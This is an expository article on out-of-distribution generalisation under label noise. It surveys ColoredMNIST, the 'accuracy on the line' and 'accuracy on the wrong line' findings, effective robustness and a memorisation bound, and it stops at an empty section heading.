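# Out-of-distribution generalisation under label noise: why benchmark results diverge from in-distribution performance

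## In-distribution scores, distribution shift and label noise

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to give right answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. The models here are classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and in many datasets some of the labels are wrong. These errors are called label noise, and the noise rate, η, is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Shifted data and wrong labels can each make a benchmark score misleading. Together they make the score even harder to interpret, because the effect of the wrong labels depends on which features of the data change.

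### Scores on familiar and on shifted data

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled data set aside before training. These examples come from the same source as the training data, so the share the model classifies correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share it classifies correctly in data from a different source. For a pneumonia detector trained on one hospital's scans, ID accuracy is measured on unseen scans from that hospital, and OOD accuracy on scans from another hospital.

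ID test sets are partly an artefact of how people prepare data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The makers of MNIST took digits collected from different writers under different conditions and shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it discards information about what varies from writer to writer.

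*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) divides distribution shifts into two types. Under domain shift, the test data come from a domain absent from training, such as a wildlife camera at a new site. Under subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and test data but in different proportions. The paper's example is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds shown against water or land. Most training pictures show a bird against its expected background, while the test data may contain many more birds against the other background.

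Under subpopulation shift, each dataset e is a mixture P_e = Σ_g π_g^e Q_g, where Q_g is the distribution of group g and π_g^e is its share. Only the shares change between datasets. Accuracy on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, which is called the worst-group accuracy. For example, if a model gets 98% of the usual pictures and 40% of the exceptions right, and the exceptions make up a tenth of the data, its average accuracy is 92.2%. On a test set made up only of exceptions, its accuracy would fall to the worst-group figure of 40%.

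Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier f that minimises the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The loss ℓ penalises disagreement with the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. A large network can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. If 200 of 1,000 training photographs are mislabelled, a network that had learned only the true rule would agree with 800 of the labels. An interpolating network agrees with all 1,000, so it misclassifies 200 photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that modern models commonly reach zero training error on noisy data.

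### Kinds of label noise

The simplest kind of label noise is uniform, or symmetric, noise. Every label has the same probability η of being wrong, and with K classes, each wrong class has probability η/(K − 1). Mis-clicks are the closest real-world example, but uniform noise is mainly used in experiments, because researchers can add it to a clean dataset at any rate they choose.

Under class-conditional noise, the chance that an example receives a given wrong label depends only on its true class, so every cat is equally likely to be labelled a dog. A table of probabilities T describes this noise, where T_ij is the chance that an example of class i receives label j. The noise arises wherever some classes look alike and annotators lack the expertise to tell them apart. For example, annotators confuse cats with dogs more often than with aeroplanes.

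Instance-dependent noise drops that last assumption, so the chance of an error depends on the individual input as well as its class. A blurred cat in poor light, for example, is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) argues that this pattern best describes real annotation errors, because ambiguous and rare images are mislabelled more often. It lists crowd-sourcing, automated annotation and inattention among the causes. The paper is about detecting inputs that a classifier should not try to classify, but the noise rates it collects are useful here. In CIFAR-10N, a set of crowd-sourced labels for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, three people labelled each picture. A majority vote leaves about 9% of labels wrong, one annotator picked at random gives 17%, and the worst of the three gives 40%. In a subset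 of Clothing1M, whose labels come from shopping websites, the rate is 38%.

Noise can also concentrate in one subgroup. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each group g its own noise rate η_g and studies the case where η_g is positive for a few groups and zero for the rest. The noise in that study is synthetic, but similar noise could arise in practice if annotators knew one group less well or if one clinic kept poor records. The overall rate η would barely change, since a group that makes up 5% of the data and has 40% of its labels wrong adds only two percentage points.

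Most experiments report little about label noise except its rate, which would be enough if the structure of the errors did not matter. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tested whether it matters on CIFAR-10. They degraded each picture by a known amount, for instance with fog, blur or reduced contrast, had four models classify the degraded copy, and used the answer of one model, chosen at random, as the training label. For comparison, they used an older benchmark in which imperfect models label the original pictures. They then trained classifiers on the original pictures with these labels, once by ERM and once by Co-Teaching, a method for noisy labels. In Co-Teaching, two networks pass each other the examples with small loss, on the assumption that wrong labels produce large loss.

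| Origin of the wrong labels | Noise rate | ERM accuracy | Co-Teaching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect raters | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| Imperfect raters | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| Imperfect raters | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |

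At noise rates of 10% to 20%, the source of the label errors makes little difference. Near 48%, Co-Teaching leads ERM by 2.5 points on rater errors but trails it by about 16 points on corruption errors. How strongly the errors depend on the individual image does not explain this reversal, because Islam and colleagues' measure of this dependence is similar in all three high-noise settings (0.152, 0.140 and 0.171).

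A better candidate explanation is how the wrong labels are distributed across classes. Under Gaussian noise, the share of pictures labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points, and only about a quarter of the pictures with that label are frogs. Under rater errors, no class's share rises by more than 8 points. Islam and colleagues also suggest that the wrong labels fit the degraded pictures and so no longer produce large loss. That may well add to the harm when the learner trains on degraded pictures, but it can't fully explain the collapse, because Co-Teaching also collapses on clean ones. The evidence is narrow (one dataset, three training runs per setting, and errors that depend on which four models vote), and the labels that most resemble human disagreement come from the mild corruptions, where the structure of the errors made little difference. Still, it is enough to show that methods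 can rank differently on two datasets with the same η.

### Invariant, spurious and nuisance features

Whether a wrong label harms performance under distribution shift depends on which features the classifier uses to fit it. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not under the shift. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the true label holds in every distribution considered.

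Nuisance features, such as sensor grain or the exact arrangement of the clouds, have no relation to the label, but they can identify a single photograph. Suppose an annotator has labelled a cow in a pasture as a camel. The animal's shape and the landscape both predict "cow", so a network that fits the wrong label has to use features peculiar to that photograph.

Qiao and Low divide each input into invariant, spurious and nuisance features, x = [x_inv, x_spu, x_nui]. The nuisance features far outnumber the other two kinds combined, which gives a large model room to memorise. Competing accounts of noise and shift differ over which part of x causes the trouble. In Sanyal and colleagues' theory, the shift changes the nuisance features, so a model that has used them to memorise is directly vulnerable. For Qiao and Low, the nuisance features matter because memorising carries a penalty that can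 push a model towards the spurious feature.

### The level gap and rank reversal

ID scores can be a poor guide to how accurate a model will be OOD, to which model will be most accurate, or both. The level gap is a single model's ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy, in percentage points. Suppose model A scores 95% ID and 70% OOD, and model B scores 90% and 65%. Both have a level gap of 25 points, so ID accuracy greatly overstates the OOD accuracy of each. But A is more accurate both ID and OOD, so choosing by ID accuracy still picks the better model.

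Suppose model C has 90% ID and 84% OOD accuracy, while model D has 88% and 86%. The gaps are only 6 and 2 points, but choosing by ID accuracy selects C, which does worse OOD. This is an example of rank reversal, where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Over a large collection of models, it appears as a negative correlation between the two accuracies, which Sanyal and colleagues call "accuracy on the wrong line". A developer who knows the typical level gap can subtract it from the ID score, but this does not correct a reversed ranking. Under rank reversal, every round of tuning on ID accuracy makes the choice worse. Evidence for a large level gap is therefore not evidence for rank reversal.

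### ColoredMNIST, worked through

ColoredMNIST, a small dataset often used in this literature, illustrates both failures with simple arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from the MNIST digits in three steps. They first gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Finally, they assigned each digit a colour, red or green, according to its final label, and flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test set.

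A rule that uses only the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in both training and test, because 25% of the labels are flipped in each. Against the true digit classes, it would score 100%. A rule that uses only colour scores 80% and 90% on the two training sets, an average of 85%, but 10% at test. The colour rule therefore does better than the shape rule in training and worse at test. Its level gap is 75 points, while the shape rule has none. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM scored close to the colour rule, with 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test.

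This result requires label noise. Colour agrees with the final label 85% of the time whatever η is, while shape agrees with it a fraction 1 − η of the time, so colour predicts the training labels better than shape only when η exceeds 15%.

The order of the steps matters just as much. In the original dataset, the noise is added first and the colour is based on the noisy label, so colour carries information about the label errors. If the colour were instead based on the clean label, with the same flip probabilities, and the noise were added afterwards, colour would match the noisy label either when it matched the clean label and the label did not flip, or when it differed from the clean label and the label flipped. This would happen in 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of training examples and 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30% of test examples.

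| Rule | Colour follows noisy label: training | Colour follows noisy label: test | Colour follows clean label: training | Colour follows clean label: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% | 67.5% | 30% |

When colour follows the clean label, the colour rule still has a level gap of 37.5 points, but shape is ahead both in training and at test, so the ranking no longer reverses. The reversal does not return at any other noise rate η below 0.5. If γ is the share of training examples whose colour matches the clean label, shape leads colour in training by (1 − γ)(1 − 2η), which is positive whenever γ is below 1 and η is below 0.5.

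Descriptions of the dataset do not always make the order clear. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on another training method for shifted data, gives the usual figures of 90%, 80% and 10%, but describes them as the chance that a green digit is between 5 and 9. Someone rebuilding the data from that sentence alone could easily tie colour to the digit instead of the noisy label. Sanyal and colleagues change the test set to one without label noise, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

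Which order is more realistic depends on how the labels were produced. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) call the original dataset anti-causal, meaning that the label helps to produce the feature, and point out that many datasets with human labels may not work this way. If an annotator mislabels a cow as a camel, for example, the background of the image doesn't change. They built variants that link colour to the label in other ways. On the original dataset and on a variant where a hidden common cause links colour and label, ERM does poorly however much data it gets. On a variant where the link comes only from selecting which examples to include, ERM does about as well as the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for invariant features.

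The version in which colour follows the clean label resembles that last case. Given the shape, colour provides no further information about the noisy label, so ERM with unlimited data gains nothing from using it. Qiao and Low's theory also assumes that the noise is added after the spurious feature. If label noise makes a network rely more on colour in this setting, the cause must be the limited size of the training set and the memorisation needed to fit the labels that each rule gets wrong, which are 25% for shape and 32.5% for colour.

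## The view that in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the shift in ColoredMNIST to reverse the ranking of its two rules. Most shifted test sets come from more ordinary changes, such as a second round of photographs or a camera in a new place. On many of them, models that score higher ID also score higher OOD, so regularly that one score almost determines the other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) collected the main evidence for this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, and the pattern is now known by that title.

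Older theory gave little reason to expect in-distribution (ID) accuracy to predict out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Its bounds had the form |acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d, where d measures how different the two distributions are. When d is large, a model with 90% ID accuracy can have almost any OOD accuracy under such a bound, and two models with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy.

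### The linear fits

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The models learned only from ID data, except for some networks that had first been pretrained on other images. They then measured each model's accuracy on an ID and an OOD test set and plotted the two accuracies as one point.

Raw accuracies can't follow a sloping straight line indefinitely, because they stop at 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore put both axes on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a small gain near the top counts for as much as a large one in the middle. The points then lie close to a line:

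Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = m · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + k

The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in transformed OOD scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
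| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a remake of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The linear fit in the last row is loose, but the others are very tight. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied the models' hyperparameters, stopped training at different points, and trained on as little as 1% of the data. Each change moved models along the same line. They did not vary label noise, which Sanyal and colleagues later found can reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

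### Levels and rankings on the line

A point on the diagonal of such a plot has equal ID and OOD accuracy. The lines Miller and colleagues found mostly run below the diagonal, so OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy.

On a line with m = 1 and k = −0.5, a model with 80% ID accuracy has an expected OOD accuracy of 63.4%. Expected OOD accuracy is 78.3% at 90% ID accuracy, 87.4% at 95%, and 96.6% at 99%. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy shrinks from 16.6 points to 2.4, so the line gives a developer a better estimate of OOD accuracy than subtracting a fixed gap would.

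However, models with higher ID accuracy still have higher predicted OOD accuracy as long as m is positive, because Φ and its inverse are both increasing. Real models scatter a little around the line, which can change the order of models with similar accuracy. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on several of their shifts, every model trained by ERM on ID data falls within one percentage point of its predicted OOD accuracy. If so, two such models can swap ranks only if their predicted OOD accuracies differ by at most two points.

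### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a training method can appear to make models robust when it has only made them better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They fit a baseline β to ordinary models, so that β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect at ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that baseline:

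ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Their example compares a model that scores 80% ID and 75% OOD with one that scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. On the line from the previous example, the expected OOD accuracies are 63.4% and 78.3%. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of +11.6 points and the second has −2.3, although the second is one point more accurate on the shifted data.

A high ρ is not useful by itself because, as Miller and colleagues point out, anyone can move a model above a probit line by mixing its answers with random guesses. Suppose a ten-class model scores 95% ID and 87.4% OOD, exactly on the line. If it guesses at random half the time, it scores 52.5% and 48.7%, which puts it 15.6 points above the line but makes it a much worse classifier. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes the OOD accuracy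 of the model it started from. For example, on a test of consistency across video frames, networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to their inputs averaged 6.7 points above the baseline, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but the gains among accurate models were typically one or two points. One network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the baseline. The study used natural test sets with human-reviewed labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap it measured.

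### A simple model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a theory for a simplified case with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y scatter around the mean yμ, with the same standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights w then has ID accuracy Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖)), so its probit score is just the quantity in the brackets. The shift multiplies the mean by a and the standard deviation by c, then moves the mean a distance b in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

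Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (b/(cσ)) · (w·Δ/‖w‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the random direction aligns with the classifier's weights. In high dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so this overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.003 in the 100,000 dimensions that Miller and colleagues simulated. All the classifiers therefore fall near one line.

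The argument depends on Δ being unrelated to w. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models could choose Δ to break the linear trend. A natural shift could have a similar effect. If a classifier has learned to rely on green pasture to recognise cows, and the shift moves cows onto beaches, Δ directly opposes part of w. The second term is then large, and it is largest for the classifiers that relied most on the pasture.

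### Exceptions without added label noise

Miller and colleagues listed three exceptions themselves. One is an alternative split of the wildlife photographs. Another is Camelyon17-WILDS, where models detect tumours in tissue slides and the OOD slides come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. ID accuracy is therefore almost useless for choosing between good models on that dataset.

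The remaining exception is a group of artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, notably Gaussian noise added to each pixel independently, for which R² was only 0.44. According to the paper's theory, this may be because the noise changes the correlations between pixels. When the added noise had the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the theory on one corruption, but it doesn't explain the results on the tissue slides.

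In these cases the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy mostly disappears. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that on several real datasets the models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, and that improving OOD accuracy can require giving up some ID accuracy. The paper also warns that many studies of OOD generalisation use ID accuracy to select models. Where the relation is inverse, these studies discard their best OOD models before anyone examines them. Some of the evidence for a linear relation could therefore reflect which models researchers chose to plot, although Miller and colleagues' sweep over hyperparameters and training checkpoints makes this less likely for their own datasets.

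ID and OOD accuracy can also be related in ways other than a positive or inverse line. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) includes plots with a rising line between clip art and sketches and no clear trend between two wildlife cameras. The line is vertical between sketches and photographs, where models with nearly the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy, and horizontal between infographics and quick drawings, where ID gains bring no OOD gains.

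Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, compared models' accuracy on majority and minority groups under subpopulation shift. Across architectures, hyperparameters and training durations, the results formed a rising crescent instead of a line, and the crescent was more curved when the training data contained a stronger spurious correlation. Because the curve rises, ranking models by majority accuracy still ranks them correctly by minority accuracy. But extending a straight line fitted to a few mediocre models will give the wrong minority accuracy for a very good one.

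### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious features

The strong positive correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is hard to reconcile with the concern that networks rely on spurious features, such as pasture backgrounds in photos of cows. If they do, the models that exploit these features best should score highest ID and lose the most accuracy OOD. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose that many benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would expose this. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that a benchmark meeting these conditions should not produce a strong positive correlation, though most leading benchmarks do.

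The main condition given in a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the non-causal correlations must reverse OOD, or at least become sufficiently weak. In ColoredMNIST, the shape rule is 75% accurate, so the ranking reverses only when colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of test images. If colour still matched in 80% of them, the colour rule would beat the shape rule OOD as well as in training, and the benchmark would favour models that rely on colour, which is the behaviour it was designed to detect.

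FMoW-WILDS, one of the datasets Miller and colleagues used, may not test whether spurious features are harmful. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with adjustable spurious correlations, observes that the satellite test images in FMoW-WILDS differ from the training images mainly in having been taken years later. They do not reverse the correlations seen in training, so the close linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on that dataset is weak evidence that spurious features are harmless.

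Even when OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy across a benchmark, the relationship may reverse on part of the test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of OOD examples on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering more than half the test set. Gains on the remaining examples can hide these losses. Suppose a model with higher ID accuracy than another scores 68% rather than 70% on 55% of the OOD images, but 75% rather than 60% on the rest. Its overall OOD accuracy is 71.2% rather than 65.5%, even though it does worse on most of the images. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical case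 from the study, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest.

A search that selects examples for their negative correlation will find some by chance. It could also favour mislabelled test images, since the predictions of more accurate models should match wrong labels less often. The groups share recognisable content, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Label errors remain a possible explanation because they can also cluster in particular kinds of image.

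Defenders of the linear trend can accept much of this critique. Miller and colleagues explicitly deny that all shifts follow it. The narrower claim is about the shifts that arise when people collect new data. If those shifts seldom reverse a spurious correlation, then a benchmark without a reversal represents them fairly. Selecting benchmarks because they lack the trend would also make it impossible to learn how common the trend is. Qiao and Low conjecture that ERM's failures from spurious features may be less pronounced in practice, which gives this reply some support.

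That reply defends the line as a description of typical cases better than it defends it as a safeguard. The 2026 conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and calls the pattern an artefact of misspecified datasets. This seems too strong as a claim about every line, since a remade CIFAR-10 test set was never meant to test for spurious features. But nobody has a random sample of real deployments, so the frequency of reversals is unknown, and a hospital cannot assume that its own shift is typical.

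### Newer tests of the line

Evidence from 2025 suggests that in-distribution (ID) accuracy is a less useful guide to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when choosing between similar models. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, evaluated 3,000 variants of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They measured agreement between ID and OOD rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of models the two scores put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Agreement was generally not very high, and was strongest on ImageNet-P, the mildest shift. The architectures with the best ID accuracy for their size generally did not have the best OOD accuracy.

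However, these models had similar ID accuracies, which varied by only 1.39 points on average within a family of architectures. Their OOD accuracies varied by 3.80 points on average and by up to 11.85. A narrow range of ID accuracy weakens the correlation. If models scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of one point, R² is 0.99 when their ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.14 when that standard deviation is 0.4. The variants also took their weights from three large parent networks, whereas Miller and colleagues trained their models separately. A linear trend could therefore still hold across networks ranging from weak to strong, but it would be of little help in the common situation where a developer is choosing between two candidates a fraction of a point apart.

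A high R² can also be misleading. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained over 900 model configurations on Californian census data to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. They trained each configuration once on the raw table and once on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model produces from a written version of each row. With embeddings, many models gave every person the same answer. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 61.58% of configurations did this, yet R² was higher than for the models trained on the raw table.

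The collapsed models all have identical scores, so their points coincide on the plot, and a line passing near them can fit most of the data without describing how the working models behave. In Puerto Rico, where most people fall in the lower income class, the collapsed models' constant prediction is even among the most accurate. R² also doesn't show whether the line rises or falls, since either can fit equally well. Using R² to justify selection by ID accuracy therefore requires checking the slope and looking at the points. Mattioli and colleagues also found that a linear relation on the raw tabular data did not guarantee one on its embeddings, so the relation depends on how the data are represented as well as on the shift.

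Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one shifted test set carries over to another. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and tested them on seven other datasets at successive points in training. Higher ID accuracy tends to raise all OOD scores, so they predicted each OOD score from the ID score and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, which is essentially the same measure as effective robustness. They then correlated these differences between pairs of test sets.

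The study found no consistent pattern. The correlation between two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The best ID checkpoints of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another. The study covers a single task and small fine-tuning sets of at most 128 examples. Because it removes the effect of ID accuracy before measuring the correlations, its results are not evidence against the line, but they do mean that a method that beats the line on one shifted test set may fall below it on another.

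## The view that memorised label errors reverse the relation

Miller and colleagues explain the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy by assuming that a shift moves the data in a direction unrelated to any model's weights. They also did not alter the training labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal and colleagues change both conditions. They argue that a model that memorises wrong labels starts to rely on features irrelevant to the task. If those features then shift in an unfavourable direction, the model makes many more errors OOD, and the models with the best ID accuracy can be affected most.

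### Why memorising can be cheap ID and expensive OOD

A model that fits the label "camel" to a photograph of a cow has to rely on nuisance features instead of the invariant ones, which Sanyal and colleagues call signal features.

Suppose a linear classifier predicts the positive class when its score, the weighted sum of its features, is above zero. Fitting wrong labels has given it a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 independent nuisance features, each with a standard deviation of 1. On ID data these features are high as often as low, so their contributions mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.1 × √100 = 1. They are therefore unlikely to flip the prediction for an example that otherwise scores 4.

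If a new camera moves each of these features by 0.5 in whichever direction lowers the score, the changes add up and the score falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. The example that scored 4 now scores −1 and is misclassified, although nothing about the animal has changed.

### The setting and its three conditions

The theory turns this example into a bound. Each input x has signal features and nuisance features, and some linear rule that uses only the signal features classifies every ID example correctly. The shift adds a random vector δ to the nuisance features and leaves the signal features unchanged. The trained classifier has weights ŵ and predicts the sign of ŵ·x. Let k be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight in ŵ, and let νᵢ be the average shift of feature i.

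These assumptions about the data don't break the line by themselves. Sanyal and colleagues point out that earlier experiments which found a positive relation probably met them too. The bound therefore adds three conditions on the trained classifier:

- **C1, bounded sensitivity.** Each of the k nuisance weights has a size between τ and M.
- **C2, negative alignment.** On average, the shift opposes the nuisance weights: −Σ ŵᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ |ŵᵢ| for some γ above zero.
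- **C3, small margins.** No positive score is larger than τγk.

If every nuisance feature shifts by 0.5 against its weight, as in the camera example, γ is 0.5. If features carrying half the total weight shift by 0.5 in one direction and the rest shift by 0.5 in the other, the shifts cancel and γ is zero. C3 rules out examples with classifier scores so far from zero that the average shift cannot move them across zero.

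### The bound on OOD error

Theorem 1 concerns an example with a positive score of at most C. The shift adds Σ ŵᵢδᵢ to that score, so the proof has to show that this sum is usually below −C.

The average of the sum is Σ ŵᵢνᵢ. By C2 this is at most −γ Σ |ŵᵢ|, and by C1 each |ŵᵢ| is at least τ. The shift therefore lowers the score by at least τγk on average.

The sum also varies around its average. The theorem assumes that the δᵢ are independent and sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, so their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying δᵢ by ŵᵢ multiplies its parameter by |ŵᵢ|, and the squared parameters add, so the sum has squared parameter v² = σ² Σ ŵᵢ² ≤ kσ²M².

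The prediction stays positive only if the sum lands at least t = τγk − C above its average. For any positive λ, the chance of this is at most exp(−λt + λ²v²/2), which is the standard Chernoff bound. The best choice is λ = t/v², which gives exp(−t²/(2v²)). Substituting for t and v² gives

Pr(the shifted score is zero or less) ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Take τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and C = 4.

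| Nuisance features used (k) | Average fall in score, at least | Γ | Chance of an error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 4.08 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | 0.9999 |

With 80 features, the average fall only just reaches the largest score, so the bound guarantees nothing. Doubling the number of features, k, from 100 to 200 raises the guaranteed error from 39% to nearly 100%, because the average fall grows in proportion to k while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k.

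A single example with a very large score would violate C3, but a corollary relaxes this condition. If a share ρ of the data has positive scores below half of τγk, a shift that meets C2 changes the prediction on at least ρ(1 − exp(−kτ²γ²/(8σ²M²))) of the data. With k = 200 and the other values as before, the factor in brackets is 0.998, so if ρ is 30%, the shift changes at least 29.9% of predictions.

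A different problem with C1 is that adding one nuisance feature with a weight of 0.001 would cut τ from 0.1 to 0.001 and make the bound useless, though the classifier would hardly change. The flaw is more in the formula than in the idea. Keeping the actual weights in the proof instead of replacing them with τ and M gives Γ = (γ Σ|ŵᵢ| − C)² / (2σ² Σŵᵢ²), which one tiny weight barely affects.

Two limits of the theorem matter more for interpreting the experiments. First, the shift lowers every score, which pushes positive examples across the decision boundary but negative examples further onto the correct side. So if the classes are equally common, OOD accuracy approaches 50%, not zero. Second, the theorem covers only OOD error. It can explain a large gap between ID and OOD accuracy, but the models' ranking reverses only if those with higher ID accuracy also have more or larger nuisance weights.

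### Why fitting wrong labels raises nuisance weights

Proposition 3 introduces label noise, which is absent from Theorem 1. It concerns a linear model whose weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit every training label exactly. Clean labels equal the value of the single signal feature, and wrong labels equal its negative.

Such a model needs the nuisance features because the signal feature alone cannot fit both clean and flipped labels. If the signal feature has weight a, the signal part of the prediction misses a clean label by (1 − a) times the signal and a flipped label by (−1 − a) times the signal. When a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the mean squared error is smallest at a = 1 − 2η, where it equals 4η(1 − η) times the mean squared signal. The nuisance features have to account for at least this error. The factor 4η(1 − η) is zero for clean labels, 0.19 when 5% are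 wrong and 0.64 when 20% are wrong.

The proposition is less convincing than this calculation. It gives a lower bound on the largest nuisance weight. The bound is proportional to a constant that the length of X̃⁺ξ must exceed with high probability, where X̃ contains the nuisance features of the n training examples, X̃⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and ξ is a list with +1 for each clean label and −1 for each flipped one. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the constant must be small when every label is clean. However, they assume the nuisance features are independent standard normal variables, which have no preferred direction, and every list of n plus and minus ones has the same length, √n. The length of X̃⁺ξ therefore has the same distribution whether none of the labels are wrong or a fifth of them are, so the same constants satisfy the proposition's condition for clean and noisy data.

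There is also a gap between the proposition and the theorem, because one large nuisance weight is enough for the proposition but the theorem needs many weights of at least τ. The paper acknowledges that the result covers only this one kind of interpolating model. The claim that noise produces the weights in C1 rests mainly on the simple argument about wrong labels and on simulation.

### A simulation with 300 features

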